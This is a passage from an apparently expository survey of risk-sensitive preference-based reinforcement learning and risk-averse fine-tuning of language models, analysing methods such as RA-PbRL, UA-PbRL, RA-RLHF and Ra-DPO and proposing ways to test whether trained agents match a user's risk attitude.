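Zhao and colleagues first tested RA-PbRL on a problem with 4 states, 3 actions and 6 steps, at risk levels (α) of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, with 50 trials for each setting. The baselines were the risk-neutral PbRL algorithm PbOP and ICVaR-RLHF, which uses nested CVaR. RA-PbRL's regret grew linearly at first and then more slowly, and they report that it was lower than the baselines'. Results varied more between trials when α was small.

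This comparison favours RA-PbRL in two ways. PbOP maximises the mean, so it does worse when performance is measured by CVaR. ICVaR-RLHF compares its policy with an arbitrary reference policy that does not improve, and regret counts both policies. The result does show that RA-PbRL learns to optimise its objective.

The second experiment used Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that learns to run forward. Training took 100 cycles and used 10 million time steps and 10,000 preferences, which were generated by comparing total rewards rather than by asking people. The baselines were PbOP and TRC, a safe reinforcement learning method based on CVaR. To handle continuous states and actions, Zhao and colleagues replaced the exact procedure with linear models and gradient descent, so the regret bounds no longer strictly apply. They again report lower regret for RA-PbRL. But they mention no added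 randomness, and the standard simulator is deterministic, so the experiment provides little evidence about how RA-PbRL handles risk from randomness in the environment.

Zhao and colleagues list four limitations: users compare only two trajectories at a time, rewards are linear in the features, the results depend on other restrictive assumptions, and a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds on regret. They also leave ways to reduce computation to future work. Even their small test problem has nearly a million possible trajectories (12⁵ × 4), and the policy may depend on the entire history.

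A low α also amplifies the effect of mistakes in the user's answers. Suppose the learned reward overrates a disaster by 10 units, and the disaster happens in 5% of cases. The error raises the expected return by 0.5 but raises CVaR at α = 0.05 by the full 10. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies the case in which an adversary reverses some of the answers. In its regret bound, the part due to ordinary noise grows with 1/√α (about 4.5 at α = 0.05) and the part due to reversed answers grows with 1/α (20 at α = 0.05). The paper's algorithm gives less weight to answers about unfamiliar kinds of trajectory, where one false answer can move the estimate furthest. This reduced regret in simulations with four types of attack.

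### Risk from not knowing the reward

An agent can be unsure of its return because the environment is random, as on the risky route that yields 11 or nothing, or because the learner has seen too few comparisons to know how much the user values an outcome. More comparisons reduce uncertainty about the reward but don't change the chance of an empty van. A user's risk attitude is about the randomness in the environment, and a user who enjoys gambling might still want the agent to be careful where it doesn't know what they want.

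*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) addresses uncertainty about the reward. Its method, UA-PbRL, learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and comparisons. In such datasets, some trajectories appear in many comparisons and others in very few. In one of the paper's grid worlds, 10% of segments appeared in three comparisons or fewer, while the most frequent appeared in 1,277.

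The method first estimates the probability φ that each trajectory would beat an average one. It represents this probability with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act as counts of wins and losses. With a uniform prior, 6 wins in 10 comparisons give an estimate of 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.14, while 60 wins in 100 give 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The method then uses the log-odds, log[φ / (1 − φ)], as the trajectory's reward.

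Xu and colleagues then combine this Beta distribution with the Bradley–Terry likelihood, where it has the same effect as extra wins and losses against an average trajectory. This stops rewards from growing without limit when the user makes no mistakes. A neural network learns a mean and a variance for the reward at each step. A second network learns the distribution of returns from the recorded data, using rewards sampled from the first. The policy maximises static CVaR at α = 0.1.

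The resulting distribution is only a rough measure of what the learner doesn't know. Xu and colleagues prove that their reward update converges to the best-fitting value from any starting point, so much of the spread between its results comes from stopping after a fixed number of updates. They argue that the spread is still smaller for trajectories with more comparisons. The method also draws a separate random reward for each step, but a mistake about what the user values would recur at every step. Over 100 steps with a standard deviation of 0.1 each, independent errors give the total reward a standard deviation of 1, while a single shared error gives it a standard deviation of 10.

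In Xu and colleagues' first grid-world test, a short path crossed a region where 10% of moves were random, and a longer path avoided it. The synthetic user preferred the short path in 60% of comparisons. The learned reward for the short path had a higher mean and a higher variance, and the agent took the long path. When Xu and colleagues raised the user's preference rate to 70% and 80%, the difference in means grew but the difference in variances hardly changed. This supports their claim that the variance reflects the data and not the strength of the preference.

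The table shows results for a simulated four-legged robot with a noisy region between its start and its goal. "Worst tenth" is the average return over the worst 10 of 100 episodes.

| Method | Mean return | Worst tenth | Steps in noisy region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PbRL | −1,815 | −3,092 | 58 |
| UA-PbRL maximising expected return | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53 |
| UA-PbRL with a uniform Beta distribution | −2,061 | −2,577 | 44 |
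| Full UA-PbRL | −1,896 | −2,215 | 22 |

The last two rows both use CVaR, so the learned Beta distribution appears to account for the fall from 44 steps to 22. Compared with standard PbRL, the full method's mean return was 81 points lower, but its return in the worst tenth was 877 points higher. It also had the best worst-tenth return in each of three continuous mazes, though each result comes from four training runs. In the first maze, the average was −16.6 with a standard deviation of 58.9.

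These experiments confound uncertainty about the reward with randomness in the environment. Noise in the risky region made trajectories there more varied, so similar ones were compared less often. The agent therefore had reason to avoid the region both for its noise and for its uncertain reward. A clearer test would include a noisy region with many comparisons and a region with little noise and few comparisons. An agent that avoided the second region would be responding to uncertainty about the reward.

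Xu and colleagues also tested UA-PbRL with real human preferences on two simulated robots. It had the best worst-tenth return in all four tasks, for example 932 against 270 for standard PbRL in one walking task. Xu and colleagues had added random penalties for high speed or tilting the body, but the people had judged recordings of the original, deterministic tasks, so their answers can't be used to infer how much risk of a penalty they would accept. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models, which beat their pretrained versions in 61% and 66% of GPT-4o's judgments, compared with 53% and 59% for standard RLHF.

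### Risk preferences as weights on quantiles

CVaR ignores everything outside the worst cases, and a designer may want a measure that also counts good outcomes. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, represent a risk preference by a set of weights over quantiles of the return. An action's value is

Q(s, a) = w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂ + … + w_K Z_K

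where Z₁ to Z_K are the estimated quantiles and the weights add up to 1. Equal weights give the mean, and CVaR puts all the weight on the lowest quantiles. "Preference" here means these weights. The agent trains on ordinary numerical rewards, and no user compares anything.

During training, the method, PAIQN, draws random weights at each decision so that the vehicle tries behaviour that suits different attitudes. The weights gradually approach equality, and Zhang and colleagues prove that their influence on the learned values fades. When the trained vehicle is in use, the method assumes that equal weights may be wrong. It values each action under the least favourable weights within a distance ρ of equal ones, measured by KL divergence. The solution has the form

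wₖ ∝ exp(−λ Zₖ)

where λ is just large enough to reach the permitted distance. At ρ = 0 the weights stay equal, and as ρ grows, more weight moves to the worst outcomes.

The choice of radius can change which route the delivery agent takes. Zhang and colleagues chose a radius of 0.005 for a marine task and 0.0001 for an indoor drone, based on performance in validation scenarios. Applying the radius of 0.005 to payments on the delivery agent's risky route lowers the route's value from 5.5 to 4.95, so the agent takes the safe route, which is worth 5. The radius of 0.0001 lowers the value only to 5.42, so the agent takes the risky route. Because the guard uses the least favourable weights, it can make the agent more cautious than the mean would, but never less.

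In the hardest marine simulation, with ten obstacles and eight hidden vortices, a standard quantile network with equal weights reached its goal in 73.3% of runs, PAIQN with equal weights in 82.7%, and PAIQN with the guard in 86.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from training rather than from the guard against wrong weights. Indoors, the guard made almost no difference to success (84.3% against 84.0%), and PAIQN with the guard collided slightly more often than the best standard network (7.0% against 6.0%).

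A more cautious setting was not always safer. With CVaR at α = 0.25, PAIQN succeeded in only 8.7% of the hardest marine runs, and 90.7% ended in a collision or outside the permitted area. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the information that CVaR discards. Another possible cause is that the learned quantiles describe a vehicle that later acts almost risk-neutrally, while the vehicle in these runs used CVaR at every step. All the results come from simulation.

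### The designer sets the risk level

The main objection to RA-PbRL is that α is an input, so the agent is risk-averse without representing its user's attitude to risk. In the delivery task at α = 0.5, the algorithm needs to learn only that the user prefers 5 to nothing and that the risky route yields nothing half the time. The linear user and the square-root user both prefer 5 to nothing, so both get an agent that takes the safe route, although the linear user prefers the risky one. Raising the risky route's higher reward to a million would not change the agent's choice. The same is true at every risk level Zhao and colleagues tested.

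An agent trained with UA-PbRL can act against the preferences it learns from. In the grid world, the agent avoided a path that the synthetic user usually preferred. In the four-legged robot task, when two trajectories had close returns, the synthetic user favoured the one with more steps in the noisy region, yet Xu and colleagues counted fewer such steps as a success. They tried four values of α on this task and chose 0.1 to balance caution and reward, without considering any user's attitude to risk.

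Setting α from the user's choices helps only if the reward does not already contain their risk attitude. The square-root user switches to the risky route when the upper prize passes 20, and an agent that maximises the CVaR of money at α = 2/3 switches at the same point. If the learned return is already the square root of money, an agent with the same α does not switch until the prize passes 80, because it penalises the gamble's risk twice.

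RA-PbRL can make this error because it infers differences in score from how often users give each answer. If φ can represent the curvature of the user's utility, a score fitted this way may already include it. A separate risk measure makes more sense when the return is money or another task quantity, or when the user's risk attitude violates the independence axiom.

One reply is that α can serve as a limit that protects other people, similar to the limits in the tool model of an agent, and need not represent the user's risk attitude. A separate setting is also easier to inspect and change than curvature in a reward model. Rojas and Lee treat the risk attitude as an input that can change during an agent's lifetime, so a user could adjust it without answering all the comparisons again.

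A designer could also learn the setting from choices between lotteries, but one switching point is not enough. At α = 2/3, the agent gives no value to a one-in-three chance of a prize, but the square-root user would choose a one-in-three chance of 90 over a certain 5. Answers about several lotteries could reveal this mismatch and help fit the whole weighting function G, which RA-PbRL can already use. In simulation, Tung and colleagues estimated reward weights and probability distortions together from comparisons of lotteries, so the two approaches could be combined.

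The best defence of UA-PbRL is that caution about an uncertain reward need not reflect the user's attitude to risk. An agent that searches for the highest learned return tends to find behaviour whose reward the model overestimates, much as Q-learning overvalues noisy actions. Some pessimism about rarely compared behaviour can correct this overestimation, even for a risk-neutral user. That pessimism should fade as the user answers more queries, while the agent's treatment of chance should keep following the user's risk attitude. UA-PbRL applies one α to both, so a designer cannot adjust them separately.

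## Risk-averse fine-tuning of language models

Researchers have also applied conditional value at risk (CVaR) and similar measures to language models, mostly to prevent rare toxic or harmful responses. Training a language model on preferences can involve chance in the prompt, the sampled response, disagreement among annotators and, if the model uses tools, the consequences of its actions, but a user's risk attitude concerns only some of these.

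### What is random

The prompt is random for the developer, who doesn't know what people will ask, but not for the user who wrote it. A developer may want the model to do especially well on the hardest prompts. That is a decision about which requests to prioritize, and it doesn't depend on an individual user's risk attitude.

The model samples its words, so its response is also random for the user. The user bears this risk, but unlike chance events on the road, the model could remove it by always giving the same response. If one response has the highest reward, always giving it maximises both the average reward and CVaR at every α. The two objectives can lead to different behaviour only if something prevents this, such as incomplete training or a penalty for departing from the reference model.

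The Bradley–Terry model does not distinguish disagreement among annotators from uncertainty within each annotator. If 60% of annotators choose response A over response B, the model fits a reward difference of 0.41, whether every annotator is unsure or 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. In the second case, a particular user may know which response they want. The developer's uncertainty about that user's preference resembles uncertainty about a reward fitted to too few comparisons.

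Uncertainty about the consequences of actions comes closest to the ordinary meaning of risk. An agent that books a flight or moves money can't fully control what happens next, and the user bears the result. But a reward model that scores only the text of a response can miss this risk. Suppose a language model chooses the delivery van's route, and the reward model scores each choice by its expected payment, 5 for the safe route and 5.5 for the risky one. A language model that always chooses the risky route scores 5.5 every time, so the CVaR of its score is 5.5 at every α. Training on the worst 5% of scores would therefore still produce an agent that takes the risky route, even though half its trips would earn nothing.

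The three methods below all apply to single text responses, without tools.

### Training on the worst responses in a batch

The oldest of them is risk-averse RLHF (RA-RLHF), which first appeared in 2024 and which Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) describe in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. In each round, the model writes one response to each of B prompts, and an existing reward model scores them. The algorithm keeps the B₀ responses with the lowest scores and uses only those to increase

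E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

which is the usual RLHF objective with its penalty for drifting from the reference model π_ref.

Training on failures alone would give the model few good responses to learn from. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore start from a model that they have already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text, and they introduce risk aversion gradually. For the first i₀ rounds the algorithm uses the whole batch. It then reduces the number of responses at a constant rate until only a fraction α remains. If M is the total number of rounds and ρ is the point in training at which the reduction ends, then in round m

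B₀ = B · max( α, 1 − K(m − i₀) ), with K = (1 − α) / (ρM − i₀)

rounded up to a whole number. With 100 responses per round, 100 rounds, i₀ = 30, ρ = 0.95 and α = 0.4, the algorithm uses all 100 responses up to round 30, 70 of them in round 63, and 40 from round 95 onwards.

The researchers tested this on GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. The models completed film reviews, which were meant to turn out positive, and passages from two collections of partly toxic text. Automatic classifiers supplied the rewards. The table gives GPT-2's average score on the worst prompts in a sample of 5,000, where higher is better.

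| Task | After supervised fine-tuning | Standard RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Avoiding toxicity (Jigsaw) | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Avoiding toxicity (RealToxicityPrompts) | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The RLHF and RA-RLHF figures come from three training runs each. The gains on toxicity are several times larger than the variation between runs, but the gain on film reviews is less certain, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. GPT-J's score on the worst review prompts rose from −1.51 to −1.11, but in a single run that covered only 70% of the training data. The improvement came with some loss of fluency. GPT-2's perplexity on positive reviews, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4.

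"Worst" here refers mainly to prompts. Because each batch mixes prompts, the lowest scores can come from hostile prompts as well as from unlucky responses. Suppose every response to a hostile prompt scores −1, while one in ten responses to a polite prompt scores −0.5 and the rest score 2. If half the prompts are hostile and α = 0.5, the algorithm trains only on responses to hostile prompts, and a polite user would still get the bad response one time in ten.

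RA-RLHF also improved the worst cases without sacrificing average performance. When Chaudhary and colleagues lowered α from 0.4 to 0.2 in the review task, the average reward over all prompts rose from 1.57 to 1.76, and they report that RA-RLHF beat standard RLHF over all prompts. A risk-neutral user would also want a model that scores better on average. The experiments therefore show a useful way to train small, older models on difficult prompts, but they don't show that the models adopted a particular trade-off between average and worst-case performance.

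### When "risk" means drift

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method that needs no separate reward model, starts from the formula for the best policy under the reference penalty, which gives each response's reward as β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a constant. The constant cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

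−log σ(u), with u = β log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ]

where σ is the logistic function.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, add a correction, δ, to this loss. Their method, Ra-DPO, minimises

−log σ(u − δ), with δ = β D(x, y_l) − β D(x, y_w)

D(x, y) = Σₜ Φ[ log( π_ref(z) / π(z) ) ], with z drawn from π_ref at each position t

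Here z is a possible next token (a word or part of a word), and Φ is a risk measure such as CVaR or the entropic risk measure. The parameter μ sets the level of Φ. If Φ were the mean, D would be the sum of the KL divergences between the reference model and the trained model along the response. A second version of the method, Ra-DPO₂, treats D(x, y_w) as a constant during each update, so training does not reward greater drift along the preferred response.

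The quantity inside Φ compares two models' probabilities and contains no reward or measure of harm. Suppose the reference model continues a sentence dangerously 10% of the time and safely 90% of the time. If the trained model does the same, the log ratio is 0 for both continuations, so D measures no risk. If training reduces the probability of the dangerous continuation to 1%, its log ratio rises to 2.30 and the mean log ratio to 0.14, so D increases even though the model has become safer.

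A nested risk measure normally applies to uncertainty about the environment's next state. In text generation, the next state is just the text so far plus the chosen token, so the only randomness comes from the model's own choice of tokens. Zhang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) describe risk in their abstract as deviation from the reference model's intended behaviour. They say they do not address two other risks in alignment, which are conflicts between different people's preferences and people's biased perception of uncertain events.

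Limiting drift can be worthwhile because a model that moves too far from its reference model may lose abilities. The experiments mostly measure drift, using GPT-2 Large on film reviews and models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on a dataset of 170,000 dialogues. Models trained with Ra-DPO generally drifted less than those trained with an earlier token-level method, while predicting people's preferences as well or better.

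Zhang and colleagues also compared responses with those of a GPT-4 model, using a 12-billion-parameter model as the reference point for evaluation. After adjustment for length, Ra-DPO₂ won 55.7% of comparisons, against 52.2% for the corresponding earlier method and 44.7% for DPO. A model with at most 2.8 billion parameters, trained on those dialogues, is unlikely to give better answers than GPT-4, so these win rates are weak evidence of quality. None of the results measures how bad the worst responses were.

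### One model with an adjustable risk level

RA-RLHF trains a separate model for each α. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model that takes α as an input, so that its level of caution can change without retraining. Their objective is the average, over prompts and risk levels, of

CVaR_α( G ), with G = r(x, Y) − β log( π(Y | x, α) / π_ref(Y | x) )

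where the response Y comes from the model at risk level α. CVaR applies separately to the responses for each prompt, so the worst cases can no longer all come from hostile prompts.

In each round, the algorithm takes eight prompts, picks a risk level for each from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and samples 32 responses per prompt. A small network predicts a threshold η for each prompt and risk level, below which a fraction α of the responses should fall. The algorithm moves the threshold in proportion to

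1 − (fraction of responses with G at or below η) / α

At α = 0.1, if half the responses are below the threshold, this equals −4 and the threshold falls. If a tenth are below it, this equals 0 and the threshold stays where it is. Each response then receives the score

η − (1/α) · max(η − G, 0)

so all responses above the threshold score the same, and those below it lose more points when α is small. The model trains on these scores with proximal policy optimisation.

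Liu and colleagues compared three ways of giving α to the model. One describes the risk level in words at the start of the prompt, and the others change the weights of either the model's output layer or its attention layers. For the weight-based versions, the original weights W stay fixed and training adds five small corrections:

W + m₁(α)ΔW₁ + m₂(α)ΔW₂ + … + m₅(α)ΔW₅

A small network converts α into the mixing weights m₁ to m₅, which add up to 1. Both weight-based versions worked better than the prompt, and the main tests used the attention version. In a model with 70 million parameters, it increased the parameter count by about 1% and training time by 8%.

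The researchers tested the method at risk levels not used in training. For each test prompt, the model wrote 64 responses, and the researchers averaged the scores of the lowest-scoring fraction α. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a task in which a scoring model rates harmlessness, with higher scores for safer responses. Each column corresponds to a value of α.

| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
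|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.70 | −2.53 | −2.48 | −2.26 |
| Original model with α described in the prompt | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.59 | 1.76 |
| RA-RLHF trained at α = 0.1 | 8.59 | 8.79 | 9.17 | 9.25 |
| RA-RLHF trained at α = 0.9 | 5.68 | 6.73 | 7.67 | 8.86 |
| A separate RA-RLHF model for each column | 8.63 | 8.87 | 9.21 | 9.42 |
| One risk-conditioned model | 8.68 | 8.85 | 9.20 | 9.44 |

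One model can therefore match four separately trained ones. Results were similar for a 70-million-parameter and a 2.8-billion-parameter model, which the researchers also tested on film reviews and toxic text. Because the scoring model had also supplied the training reward, the researchers used another language model, Gemma 4, to judge the smallest model's safety. Gemma 4 slightly preferred the separately trained models, which won 52.5% to 56.4% of comparisons on the harmlessness task.

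The value of α also affected the model's behaviour. Raising α from 0.16 to 0.46 in the smallest model lowered the average harmlessness score of the worst fifth of its responses from 8.55 to 6.12. When a user asked the 2.8-billion-parameter model for help with poisoning someone, it refused at all four settings, but at α = 0.8 it added that any such attempt should take place under a licensed professional's supervision.

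But it's not clear what a user would gain from a higher α. In the table, the RA-RLHF model trained at α = 0.1 beats the one trained at α = 0.9 in every column, even when 80% of the responses count, and the same was true on toxic text. Liu and colleagues argue that too much caution can make a model less helpful or less varied, but the scores in these two tasks don't measure helpfulness or variety. Results on film reviews were mixed. The smallest model scored higher at the 0.8 level when trained at α = 0.9 than at α = 0.1 (0.89 against 0.79), but much lower at the 0.2 level (0.29 against 0.66). Results varied a good deal between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.25.

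### Why the setting might stop working

Liu and colleagues put the reference penalty inside the risk measure, and this has an unexpected consequence. The best policy π* under the standard RLHF objective satisfies

r(y) − β log[ π*(y) / π_ref(y) ] = β log Z

for every response y, as the earlier algebra for the reference penalty showed. The left-hand side is G, so under π* every response to a prompt has the same G. The worst tenth of responses is then exactly as good as the average. No other policy has a higher average G, and CVaR can never exceed the average, so π* is the best policy at every α.

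Suppose a good response has a reward of 2, a bad one has a reward of 0, and the reference model gives each half the time. With β = 1, π* gives the good response 88% of the time. The penalty reduces the good response's G from 2 to 1.43, because π* gives it more often than the reference model does, and raises the bad response's G from 0 to 1.43, because π* gives it less often. Since both responses now have the same G, the bad one is no longer a worse outcome under the objective, and lowering α doesn't make it any rarer.

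A model with enough capacity and training should therefore ignore the risk setting. The differences that Liu and colleagues measured must come from the model falling short of the ideal solution, for instance because training was unfinished or only a small number of weights could change. These differences may still be useful, but they might disappear with more training or a more flexible network.

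Moving the penalty outside the risk measure would fix this. The objective for each prompt would be

CVaR_α( r(x, Y) ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In the same example, the best policy would give the bad response 12% of the time at α = 1, 1.8% at α = 0.5 and almost never at α = 0.1.

### Where the level of risk aversion comes from

None of the three methods learns the level of risk aversion from a user. In RA-RLHF and Ra-DPO, the developer chooses it before training. Risk-conditioned training uses risk levels drawn from a fixed list and lets someone choose the level later. Users who would trade off average and worst-case quality differently therefore get different behaviour only if they or the developer already know which α to enter.

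Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't solved this problem. They note that people who use CVaR in other fields usually set α by regulation or by trying several values, and that studies of energy systems often use values between 0.01 and 0.1. As a way to learn α, they point to 2021 work by Christopher Gagne and Peter Dayan, who used maximum likelihood to estimate it from people's sequences of choices.

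A similar approach could work for language models if users compared sets of responses to the same prompt. The probability of preferring set A to set B would be

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / [ 1 + exp( k · (CVaR_α(B) − CVaR_α(A)) ) ]

and the learner would choose the values of α and k that best explain the user's answers. Suppose set A contains ten responses worth 5 each, and set B contains nine worth 8 and one worth −10. Set B has the higher average, 6.2, but its worst six responses average exactly 5. A user who consistently prefers A therefore has an α below 0.6, and one who prefers B has an α above it. Sets with other proportions of bad responses would narrow the range, or show that no single α fits the user.

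Reading 20 responses of 100 words each takes about eight minutes, so a designer would probably have to describe the sets instead of showing them, for example as "nine excellent answers and one that is badly wrong". Users' choices between these descriptions would have the same weaknesses as other stated choices between lotteries, so a few broad settings would again be more suitable than a continuous scale.

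Users shouldn't control every kind of risk in this way. Toxic or dangerous responses can harm other people, which is the main argument for treating an agent as a tool with developer-set limits. Liu and colleagues likewise recommend that in medical, legal and emergency uses, developers restrict α to a range they have tested and record the levels users choose. A personal setting makes more sense where the consequences of both caution and error fall on the user. For example, one person may want a research assistant to answer whenever it is probably right, while another would rather it admitted uncertainty than gave a wrong answer one time in five.

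## Testing whether a trained agent takes the risks its user would take

Even when a designer chooses each part of the pipeline sensibly, the trained agent can gamble when its user wouldn't. Detecting this requires measuring the agent's choices. Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023) developed the concept of risk alignment for this purpose in *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They built a set of experiments in simple gridworlds and used them to test the agent of Christiano and colleagues.

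They name two shortcomings of current agents. The preference data may contain no information about risk because of how the queries are structured, and the reinforcement learning algorithm has no explicit notion of risk. However, an algorithm that maximises expected return doesn't need one if the learned return matches the user's utility. The one-page abstract gives no numerical results, so it doesn't show how far the agent's choices differed from its user's.

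### Building a test

The tester has to know the user's risk attitude exactly, which is possible with a synthetic user. The delivery agent example below illustrates the procedure with calculated figures, not experimental results.

1. The tester writes a program that answers preference questions from a known utility function, such as the square root of the payment.
2. The program compares finished trips that paid 0, 5 or 11.
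3. The learner fits a reward function to the answers, and the agent trains on it.
4. The tester offers the trained agent a choice between a certain 5 and a chance p of 11, and raises p until the agent switches to the gamble.

At the switching point, the gamble's certainty equivalent is 5. The user with linear utility switches at 45%, because 0.45 × 11 is about 5. The user with square-root utility switches at 67%, because 0.67 × √11 is about √5.

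Varying the odds has an advantage over varying the payments, because the agent encounters only payments that the user has already compared. But the agent's training has to reflect the odds being tested. The tester can keep the reward model fixed and train a new policy at each value of p, or include p in the state and vary it during training. An agent trained only on even odds would not have learned to change its choice when the odds changed.

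The table shows what a perfect optimiser would do with two kinds of answers, noisy and error-free. It assumes the learner fits a separate value for each payment, the user compares each pair equally often, and the noisy answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula and are unlimited in number. The fit to the error-free answers includes a small penalty on the squared size of the rewards because it would otherwise have no finite solution.

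| Synthetic user | Answers | User switches at | Agent switches at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Noisy | 45% | 45% |
| Square root | Noisy | 67% | 67% |
| Linear | Error-free | 45% | 50% |
| Square root | Error-free | 67% | 50% |

Error-free answers give the learner only the order of the payments, and the penalty sets the value of 5 halfway between the values of the other two. At even odds, the agent therefore values the gamble at 5, while the square-root user values it at 2.75. Testing only the linear user would have missed the problem, since the agent's switching point of 50% is close to that user's 45%. The tester needs at least two users with different risk attitudes, and the agent's switching point should move when the user changes.

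One switching point doesn't identify a whole risk attitude, so the tester should vary the gambles. Offering the same choice after the van has earned 20 tests whether the agent accounts for earlier earnings. The square-root user's switching point falls from 67% to 48%, but an agent with a Markovian reward and no record of its earnings would still switch at 67%.

The size of a mismatch is easier to judge in money. Suppose the chance of winning is 60% and the agent, which switches at 50%, takes the gamble. The square-root user values that gamble at 3.96, so taking it instead of the certain 5 costs them the equivalent of 1.04.

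### Finding the part that failed

If the agent's switching point is wrong, the tester can change one part of the pipeline at a time and measure again.

| Change | Likely fault if the mismatch disappears |
|---|---|
| Use the user's true utility as the reward | Something in reward learning |
| Ask about lotteries instead of trajectories | The questions |
| Score whole trajectories instead of single steps | The form of the reward function |
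| Fit the answers with the formula the synthetic user follows | The assumed model of choice |
| Train on the same learned reward with another algorithm | The reinforcement learning algorithm |

The tester should also calculate the switching point that the learned reward implies, which takes no training. It is

p = [ R̂(5) − R̂(0) ] / [ R̂(11) − R̂(0) ]

where R̂ is the learned return for each payment. Any difference between the user's switching point and this one comes from reward learning, and any difference between this one and the agent's comes from policy training. Suppose the reward implies 50% but an over-cautious algorithm produces an agent that switches at 67%. The agent matches the square-root user, but only because two errors cancel out, and they would not cancel for the linear user.

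To compare algorithms fairly, the tester should use the same set of answers for every agent, because changing the algorithm normally also changes which clips the user sees.

Earlier experiments cover parts of this procedure. Tung and colleagues used synthetic users with known risk attitudes, but the learned models picked actions directly, without reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues trained policies but judged them by a risk measure that the designer chose.

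### Differences that only look like risk attitudes

An agent can refuse a gamble for reasons unrelated to risk, such as discounting, which is easy to overlook. If the gamble pays out five steps later than the safe route and the discount factor is 0.95, its payment loses 23% of its value. An agent that is risk-neutral about money then switches at 59% instead of 45%, so it looks risk-averse.

Giving both routes the same length removes this problem and a related one. If a user compares clips of equal length, adding a constant to the reward for every step does not change the predicted answers, but it can change which route the agent chooses when one is longer, because the agent receives the constant more times on the longer route.

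Unfinished training can also be mistaken for a risk attitude. The tester can check for it with choices that every user who prefers more money would make the same way, such as a guaranteed 5 against a guaranteed 4, or a guaranteed 5 against a gamble that pays either 6 or 11. An agent that gets these wrong hasn't learned the task. It also helps to measure the switching point at several stages of training, to check that it has stopped changing, and to repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds.

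Turning exploration off during the test removes random choices, but it doesn't change what the agent learned while exploring, as the cliff-walking example showed for SARSA. The tester therefore also has to vary the amount of exploration during training. Swapping the positions of the two routes shows whether the agent simply tends to turn left.

### Indifference curves of trained agents

Delétang and colleagues ran the final step of such a test on five agents trained with their risk-sensitive learning rule. Each agent played 20-round games, choosing in each round between a fixed payment and a normally distributed one. The fixed payment and the average of the risky one changed from game to game, so the agent had to discover both by trying them. The researchers recorded how often the agent chose the fixed payment in the last round, over 30 runs of every combination of the two amounts. An indifference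 curve connects the combinations at which the agent chooses each option half the time.

The agents had risk settings b of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where negative values should make them risk-averse. The risky payment had a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. This rule values a payment at mean + (b/2) × variance, so an agent with b = −1 should accept a fixed payment of 0.75 instead. As b increased, the curves mostly shifted as expected, from agents accepting a fixed payment below the risky average to agents requiring one above it.

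The agent with b = 0 should have been risk-neutral but was slightly risk-averse. Delétang and colleagues believe that noisy exploration during training caused this. Uneven sampling of the kind Haupt and Narayanan studied is another possible cause. A tester can't assume that a neutral setting produces a neutral agent, and should measure the risk attitude of an agent trained with that setting as a baseline.

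Oddly, the two risk-averse agents also chose almost at random over a large range of payments, and their choices seemed to depend only on the risky option's average payoff. The researchers have no clear explanation. Reporting a single switching point instead of the full curve might have hidden this behavior.

They also trained agents in a gridworld where wind pushed the agent in a random direction half the time. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal within 25 steps and lost 1 for each step in water. Over 1,000 trial runs, time in the water rose steadily with b. The most risk-averse agent took the longest route and sometimes failed to reach the goal, so counting accidents alone would have made it look like the best of the five. In both experiments the agents received their rewards directly, without a user, so the results test the algorithm but not preference learning.

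### What a standard benchmark measures

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning with two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Its six simulated teachers are meant to reproduce some of the irrationality of real people.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the segment with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Follows the Bradley–Terry formula |
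| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Discards pairs in which both totals are too low |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the segment |

None of these teachers has a risk attitude, because each compares sums of the true reward over segments that have already happened, never lotteries. Later work has reused these teachers. For example, *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy preferences, adopts several of them.

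Giving the Oracle teacher a concave utility function would not change its answers, because the segments would stay in the same order. It would change the Stoc teacher's answers, and also the Equal teacher's if it judged closeness by utility. For example, a user with square-root utility who declares a tie whenever two utilities are within 1.5 would call segments with returns of 11 and 5 equal, but not segments with returns of 5 and 0.

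The two algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers but often did poorly with the Stoc teacher. This is a problem for risk alignment because the Stoc teacher's mistakes contain information about utility gaps that the Oracle's perfect answers lack.

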